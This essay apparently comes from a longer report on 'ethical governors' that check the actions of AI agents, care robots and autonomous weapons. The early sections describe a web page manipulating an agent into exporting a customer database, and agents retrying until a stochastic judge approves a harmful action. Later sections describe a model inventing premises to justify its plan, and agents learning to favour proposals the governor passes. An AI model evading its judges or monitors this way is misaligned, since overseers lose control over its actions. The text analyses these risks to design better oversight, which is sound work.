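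Manipulation is especially serious when the same model proposes and judges the action. If a web page leads the agent to export a customer database, it may also lead the agent to judge that the export is permitted. A separate judge that never reads the page is harder to manipulate this way, but it may need the page's contents to assess whether the export makes sense, and passing on the text exposes the judge to the same attack.

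A judge's answers can also vary, so an agent that can retry may eventually get a harmful action approved. Suppose a judge correctly blocks a harmful action 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent. An agent that makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts would not be fully independent, but the builder should still limit retries and make an earlier refusal binding on later versions of the same proposal. A formal rule always returns the same verdict on the same facts, although the agent may still find a way to change the facts the rule receives.

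### How framing changes a model's judgement

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models give consistent moral judgements. Their four scenarios involved lying to a mother with dementia, dividing a library budget, choosing between two hospital programmes, and dismissing a remorseful employee. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts that appealed to duties, three to consequences and three to virtues. Three small open models answered all 36 prompts.

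Gemini-based software and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic. The researchers then compared the three answers within each group, which gave 108 pairs. The table shows how many of the 12 pairs in each cell they judged inconsistent.

| Prompts appeal to | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Consequences | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Virtues | 0 | 2 | 1 |

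The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from the prompts about duties in the scenario about the mother, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all the tests, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

Even the lower figure is hard to interpret, because some prompts in the same group argue for opposite conclusions, although Nokhiz and colleagues describe them as differing only in phrasing. In the dementia scenario, one prompt says that lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth. Another says that telling her the truth puts a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both then ask whether "this" is morally correct, but "this" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second.

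The test for inconsistency is also too strict in places. In one answer, the moral correctness of the choice depended on motives and consequences, while in another it depended on weighing honesty against harm and on long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues treated these answers as inconsistent because they aren't equivalent, but a thoughtful person could give both without contradiction. The library scenario has a clearer contradiction, between an answer that endorsed funding small branches and one that accepted that favouring busy branches might be justified.

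The study is therefore weak evidence that models give contradictory answers when someone merely rewords a question. It is more relevant to whether a one-sided description can change their answers, which matters for a governor because the governed agent often describes its own proposal. An agent could describe lying to a patient as comfort, or withholding comfort as honesty. A builder should at least give the judge the raw tool call and the facts around it, without the agent's argument for the action.

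The models were also small, at 7 to 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more stable. A further problem is that several of the Llama answers that Nokhiz and colleagues print describe the matter as complex and dependent on the circumstances. That may be a sensible response to a person who wants advice, but a governor has to permit or refuse the action.

### Dividing the work between rules and a model

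A formal design still needs a language model to turn text into facts, much as a robot's governor needs sensors. GRACE's moral module has to identify "the park" as a location and detect that a message announces a plan for self-harm. If it misclassifies the message as a joke, the module will not apply the reporting rule.

The more facts a rule depends on, the more likely a model is to get at least one wrong. If a model gets each fact right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five facts for a rule right about 90% of the time. A long rule with many exceptions could therefore be less reliable in practice than a short one, even if the long rule would handle more cases properly given the correct facts.

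Still, recognising a fact is usually a narrower task than making a moral judgement. A clinic can collect messages, have clinicians mark those in which a patient announces self-harm, and count how many of these the model misses and how many harmless messages it flags. To test the model's moral judgements, the clinic would first need agreement on the right answers, including whether to respect the second patient's wish.

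## Deciding whether a governor should be used at all

Suppose a hospital is considering using a robot to take medicines to patients. The robot has a governor that checks every delivery against the law, the hospital's policies and the patient's wishes. Even if the governor works as designed, the hospital's director still has to decide whether a machine should do this job.

The governor's value depends on what would happen without it. If the hospital would use the robot anyway, a governor that blocks some bad deliveries is an improvement. If the director approves the robot only because it has a governor, the bad deliveries that the governor misses would not have happened without it. An officer approving a weapon or a regulator approving a car faces the same choice, although their mistakes can do far more harm.

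### Filtering acts without understanding reasons

A nurse who withholds a confused patient's pills understands why consent matters, while the governor blocks the delivery only because the entry for consent is "unknown". Some critics think this difference matters even when both reach the same result.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that rules can't capture moral judgement, which extends the problem of open texture from law to morality. The other is that even a robot that always picks the right action can't act for the right reasons. They compare such a robot to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the rules of war but is unmoved by the reasons behind them, and to a soldier who fights out of racial hatred but kills only lawful targets. Most people would be uneasy about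 sending either soldier to war.

A defender can reply that a governor is equipment, like the guard on a saw, and nobody expects a saw guard to have good motives. On this view, the relevant reasons belong to the people who wrote the rules. This is convincing for the medicine robot but less so for a weapon that selects a particular person to kill, because the people who wrote its rules never considered that person.

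Purves and colleagues accept that their objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept the awkward consequence that their argument counts against a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians, but not against an ordinary one that kills whoever steps on it. They would weigh that objection against the lives the smarter mine might save. The example suggests that who gets killed matters more here than motives do.

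In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that the word "governor" is misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, but a commander who wants a target destroyed may want the ethical governor to give way. Matthias claims this clash of interests makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design. For example, the commander's side can loosen the limit on collateral damage by rating the target higher for military necessity.

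"Impossible" seems too strong, since organisations do accept controls they dislike when outsiders can inspect them. But the objection shows that whoever wants the machine to act shouldn't have sole control of the rules. A hospital has a milder version of the problem, because an understaffed ward will want fewer refusals.

Matthias also thinks that correcting deviations from a reference action leaves out conscience and dissent. Arkin's group insists that a robot should refuse unlawful orders, and their governor can refuse an order that breaks its stored rules, but it has no way to reject the rules themselves. If a coder leaves refugee camps off the list of protected places, a soldier may still refuse to attack one, but the governor has no rule that would make it refuse.

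Matthias also objects that Arkin's proposal confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules. A strike can be lawful and still wrong, so an approver should treat a governor that checks the laws of war as evidence of legal compliance only. Matthias adds that experiments with "moral" robots amount to ad hoc regulation outside public scrutiny and democratic control. Publishing the rules would partly address that complaint, but probably wouldn't satisfy him. In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), he says that autonomous war robots would be defensible only in an alternative universe.

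### Who answers for what the governor permits

A court can try a soldier who murders a civilian, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can fairly be blamed when a fully autonomous weapon does the killing. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, explains that he considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and found serious difficulties with blaming each. The programmer could not foresee the particular attack, the officer did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

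Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, reply that people can accept responsibility in advance. They built a prototype called the responsibility advisor, which takes the operator through five steps before a mission:

1. It checks the operator's identity, authority and date of training.
2. The operator selects a mission that a superior has already approved.
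3. It displays each obligation to use force in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator acknowledges them one by one.
4. It displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

Those who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code also bear responsibility for their part.

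The advisor also manages overrides. If the governor has blocked a shot, two people must authorise it separately, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The system then notifies US military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator can stop a strike at once. This arrangement is much safer than the switch on each of the governor's constraints, which one person could use to permit or stop a strike. Arkin and colleagues also suggest that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits a strike, so that the system can err only by not firing.

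An experimenter playing a naive user tested the advisor on two scenarios. One was the gathering in a cemetery, and the other came from video footage in which a helicopter crew fires on three insurgents, wounds one of them, and is then told to kill the wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions in both cases, but the test didn't establish whether a tired operator would read them or whether reading them would change anyone's behavior, which the group planned to study later.

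Whether advance acceptance works depends on what goes wrong. After an override, it is clear whom to blame, because two named people have chosen to fire against a warning. If a rule was badly written, investigators can trace it to its author. But if the recognition software mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one, the operator has agreed to the rules but not to that mistake. Arkin and colleagues keep opaque machine learning out of the ethical components so that people can inspect every rule. But the recognition software will usually be a learned model, and the operator can't find out how often it fails by inspecting the rules.

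A better advisor would display that failure rate. Without it, the officer's typed name mainly records who has agreed to take the blame. If an officer knows that one in twenty of the vehicles the robot labels as military will be civilian, and still sends the robot into a crowded town, it is fair to hold the officer responsible.

Outside war, the law can fill much of the gap in responsibility. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, cite proposals to make manufacturers or owners of self-driving cars fully liable, or to require all users to pay into an insurance scheme. They compare this to the law on dogs, whose owners are liable for bites they did not order and could not fully prevent. They admit that insurance won't satisfy people who want somebody punished. Compensation and a duty to fix the fault may be enough for most patients given a wrong dose, but they would not be enough after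 a massacre.

### Decisions that people should keep

The medicine robot could report a patient's refusal to a nurse and wait. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that this kind of design is usually enough. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but people train it to be safe without expecting it to reason about ethics. An AI system called Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do.

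They would therefore build safe robots and stop calling them moral. They also want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics until somebody gives better reasons for building them. The dispute is partly about words. In a joint response by machine ethicists, Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) count a machine as implicitly ethical if its design avoids unethical consequences, which covers many safe robots. A governor is explicitly ethical because it represents norms and applies them.

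Formosa and Ryan reply that safety isn't enough when inaction would let someone come to harm, when the machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with a value such as autonomy. They add that a machine should make such a decision only if passing it to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. A car that has to brake within a second meets both conditions. Their example of a patient who refuses medicine meets the first but usually fails the second on a staffed ward, where a nurse can come and talk to the patient.

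A governor can also take decisions away from the people it is meant to protect. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking at home when her partner attacks her. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser, a governor with a single rule, detects alcohol and the engine won't start. They also ask whether a home robot should bring an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. An adult who understands the risk is entitled to the wine, so a governor that refused it would be enforcing health advice as if it were law.

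The car's builder could let the driver override the lock, and have the car record the override and alert the police. Drunk drivers would use the override too, so the builder has to weigh the crashes it would allow against the people it would free. That trade-off is hard even with one rule. A governor with two hundred rules involves many such trade-offs, and its designers may have noticed only a few.

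Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it is inconsistent to defend moral machines by saying that robots are too unpredictable to program case by case, while also asking the public to trust them. Using a governor is a good answer to this objection because its rules can be predictable even if the robot's proposals aren't, but the answer fails if another unpredictable model applies those rules.

They also fear that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan reply that this becomes a danger only when such machines are widespread, and that people should choose carefully which decisions to hand over. Neither side offers measurements, but precautions are easy to take. The hospital, for example, could have nurses handle every refusal of medicine and leave the robot to check names and doses.

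### Justifying an opaque decision afterwards

Benzmüller and Lomfeld defend machine reasoning by comparing it to how people justify themselves. Much of moral psychology holds that people act on quick emotional intuitions and work out their reasons later. Under Benzmüller and Lomfeld's "social reasoning model", society can disregard that intuition as long as the action and the reasons given for it meet shared moral or legal standards. For example, a judge may have a hunch about a case before writing the judgment, but the appeal court reviews the written judgment rather than the hunch.

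They then treat an opaque AI system as a source of intuitions. On this view, nobody needs to see inside the system if a second component can give acceptable reasons for what it does. That component could use deontic logic to reconstruct the decision or find a different argument for it, or it could be a second neural network that produces reasons for the first one's output. Over time, the first system could learn from whether the second component can justify its decisions.

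The comparison leaves out cases where the hunch matters legally. Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant because of her race and then cites her income, which is slightly below the advertised minimum. The stated reason is lawful and true, but a court may ask whether he applied the same minimum to white applicants. An opaque system that had learned to reject certain tenants could produce an equally respectable reason for each rejection.

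A program that searches for justifications may also find one for almost anything. When Benzmüller's group encoded a dispute between two hunters over a fox, theorem provers derived a ruling for each hunter from different premises. This is useful to a judge, who can compare the premises, but it would be dangerous in a governor that could choose whichever premises supported the machine's plan.

Benzmüller and Lomfeld also want the governor to assess intended actions, so that it could stop any that have no justification. But checking beforehand isn't enough if the governor approves whatever it can justify, because it will just produce the same rationalisations earlier.

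Whether a governor approves an action depends on how much support it requires. Suppose the hospital's rules about blood and the staff lift are unranked. A governor that needs support in only one acceptable outcome will approve either taking the lift or staying out. A governor that requires support in every acceptable outcome will approve neither, and will have to fall back on a default or call a person. The stricter test refuses more often, but the actions it approves are supported whichever acceptable outcome is chosen.

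The builder also has to set the rules and priorities before the machine proposes anything, and take the facts from a source the machine doesn't control. Otherwise the search can add whatever premise the proof is missing, as GPT-4o did in the case of the feverish patient. To test a finished governor, reviewers could give it several hundred actions they agree are wrong and count how many it approves.

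Training on the governor's verdicts brings back the problem of norm avoidance. A delivery robot that learns which proposals pass may come to favor proposals that are easy to justify, which aren't always good. Benzmüller and Lomfeld expect the differences between the two layers to gradually disappear. That would be good if the robot had improved, but if the reason-giving component is a neural network that also learns, it may have learned to agree with the robot. Keeping the formal rules fixed during training would rule this out.

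The reasons people give for their decisions are also effective because other people respond to them. A court's judgment can be appealed, and critics can quote it in later cases. If the medicine robot makes 400 deliveries a day, it will produce 400 justifications a day, and nobody will read them unless the hospital assigns someone to read a sample.

### Could robots behave better than soldiers?

Arkin's case for governed weapons rests on comparison with people. Soldiers commit atrocities, and he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq that found disturbing attitudes towards civilians. On his view, a robot doesn't have to be perfect, only better than they are. Marchant and colleagues, who include Arkin, list reasons to expect this:

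- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
- Its designers can leave out anger and fear.
- It may have better sensors and combine more information before firing.
- It can monitor the soldiers it works with and report violations.

The article also mentions the USS Vincennes, a warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. One suspected cause is that the crew, under stress, fitted new information to what they already believed. The article claims that designers can build robots without this weakness.

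These are reasons to investigate the claim, but not yet evidence for it. In *Ronald C. Arkin*, a profile of Arkin's 2009 book, Park notes that Arkin's argument starts by supposing that all the other necessary technology exists. That includes reliable recognition of civilians, which is the hardest part. A robot without fear can still mistake a wedding for a military gathering, and a thousand robots running the same software may all make the same mistake.

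In the same profile, the human rights lawyer Sarah Knuckey calls the book foundational but suspects that many lawyers will find it too optimistic. Lawyers have argued for years about core terms such as "direct participation in hostilities", so a programmer has no settled meaning to encode. Philip Alston, also a human rights lawyer, thinks reducing the laws of war to formulas is much more problematic than Arkin suggests. He also thinks the Pentagon's funding of this research has helped to soothe the consciences of people who want to minimise their own casualties and maximise the enemy's.

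Alston's remark about motives doesn't refute Arkin, but it shows that the comparison of robots with soldiers leaves out how often commanders choose to fight. Robots could wrongly attack civilians in a smaller share of engagements and still make more such attacks in total. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 2% of engagements and robots in 1%. If commanders fight three times as often with robots because none of their own soldiers will die, 1,000 engagements with soldiers produce 20 wrongful attacks and 3,000 with robots produce 30.

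The comparison between governed robots and soldiers also leaves out an option that Arkin's group describes. When a human operator controls the weapon directly, the group's system can warn that a shot would violate a constraint and require a second pull of the trigger. Such a warning could prevent some crimes of anger without letting a machine choose targets. To justify autonomy, its supporters would need to show that governed robots do better than soldiers who have this kind of help.

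Sparrow's later paper, *Robots and respect*, argues that killing people with autonomous weapons fails to show them the respect that even enemies are owed. Better performance can't meet this objection. Sparrow concedes that what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention, and that the theoretical case for calling these weapons "evil in themselves" is weaker than some critics claim, but he still thinks the case is strong enough to require a ban. Since conventions can change, the argument may lose force if people get used to such weapons, but an approver has to work with the conventions that exist now.

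### Weapons, care and roads compared

The objections don't have the same force everywhere.

| | Weapons | Care | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person decide in time? | Often, if the robot can hold fire | Usually, if staff are nearby | Not in an emergency |
| Cost of a wrong refusal | A missed target or undefended soldiers | A missed dose or late help | A blocked road or a crash |
| Cost of a wrong permission | Unlawful killing | Loss of privacy, dignity or health | Injury or death |
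| Have the people at risk agreed? | No | Often, and they can withdraw | Passengers have; pedestrians have not |

The case for letting a governor decide is strongest for self-driving cars, because a car in an emergency can't wait for a person to decide. Formosa and Ryan add that self-driving cars might save thousands of lives a year. That supports the cars more directly than their governors, since most of those lives would be saved by better driving rather than by better choices about whom to hit. But a governor also makes routine decisions, such as when a car may cross a solid line.

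In care settings, a narrow governor looks defensible if staff handle the disputed cases. The main dangers are that vulnerable people become attached to a machine and that managers use the machine to excuse neglect. A governor can do little about either, so the hospital has to address both through staffing.

Autonomous weapons that target people are the hardest to approve. The objections about motive, responsibility and respect apply fully to them, and the people at risk never agreed to be put at risk. Formosa and Ryan, who generally favour building moral machines, think such weapons should either be banned outright or be considered very carefully before anyone uses them.

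### The law and the record of use

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, campaigners first wanted a total ban, then a ban on offensive weapons, and then a requirement of "meaningful human control". The paper calls this last idea muddled and says the major powers would obviously never accept a ban. In 2023 the states asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in 2026. A rule requiring human control would directly affect governors, because an automatic check on a machine's choice of target is not the same as a person's control over that choice.

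Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. In 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called ASIMOV, which funds ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not build such systems itself. A good benchmark would let an approver compare two governors on the same cases, but someone would still have to decide what score is high enough.

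The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. For high-risk civilian systems, it requires automatic logs, stated levels of accuracy, and human overseers who can interrupt the system. A governor can help produce the logs, but it can't serve as the human overseer.

Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever adopt his governor. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he said. The army had given the project $300,000 over three years, less than any of his earlier defence grants.

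None of the tests described so far tracked an explicit ethico-legal governor in routine use on a ward, a public road or a battlefield. Companies do run simpler, related systems every day, such as engines that enforce access rules written in Rego or Cedar, and nuTonomy had a small rulebook in its production code. Unless the manufacturer can produce a record of a governor in routine use, the hospital director should assume that there is none to rely on.

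### What an approver should ask for

The director needs the rules in a form that nurses, patients and lawyers can read, with the name of whoever set each priority. People outside the manufacturer should then look for situations that the rules handle badly. They could ask what happens when a patient is asleep, when two patients share a surname, or when a doctor changes a prescription while the robot is in the corridor. In each case, they should check what the robot will do as well as whether the rule sounds right.

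If the manufacturer offers a mathematical proof, the director should ask exactly what it proves and what it assumes. A proof that the robot never delivers a medicine without recorded consent doesn't rule out a delivery based on an outdated record. The proof also applies only to the software version the manufacturer checked, so an update requires a new one.

Error rates for the sensors and databases matter at least as much. Suppose the robot identifies the patient correctly in all of 300 test deliveries. A robot with a true error rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of that perfect score, and at 400 deliveries a day it would misidentify an average of four patients daily. As a rough guide, n tests without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above 3/n. To rule out an error rate above one in 10,000 deliveries, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 error-free tests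 in conditions like those on the ward.

The hospital should also try the robot with its own patients and staff, and compare the results with those from a similar ward without one. The trial should count missed doses and complaints as well as wrong deliveries, since a governor can avoid every wrong delivery by refusing to make most deliveries. It should include patients who are confused, who are deaf or who speak another language, because the robot is most likely to misjudge their consent.

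Finally, the director should require a log of every refusal, with the rule behind it, the facts the governor relied on, and what happened to the patient afterwards. If nurses override nine refusals in ten, either the rules are too strict or the nurses have stopped reading the reasons. The log won't show which deliveries the governor wrongly allowed, so somebody outside the ward also has to check a random sample of the allowed deliveries. The first approval could cover a single ward and only medicines that do little harm if they arrive late. It could also expire on a set date and specify how many wrong deliveries will lead the hospital to withdraw the robot.
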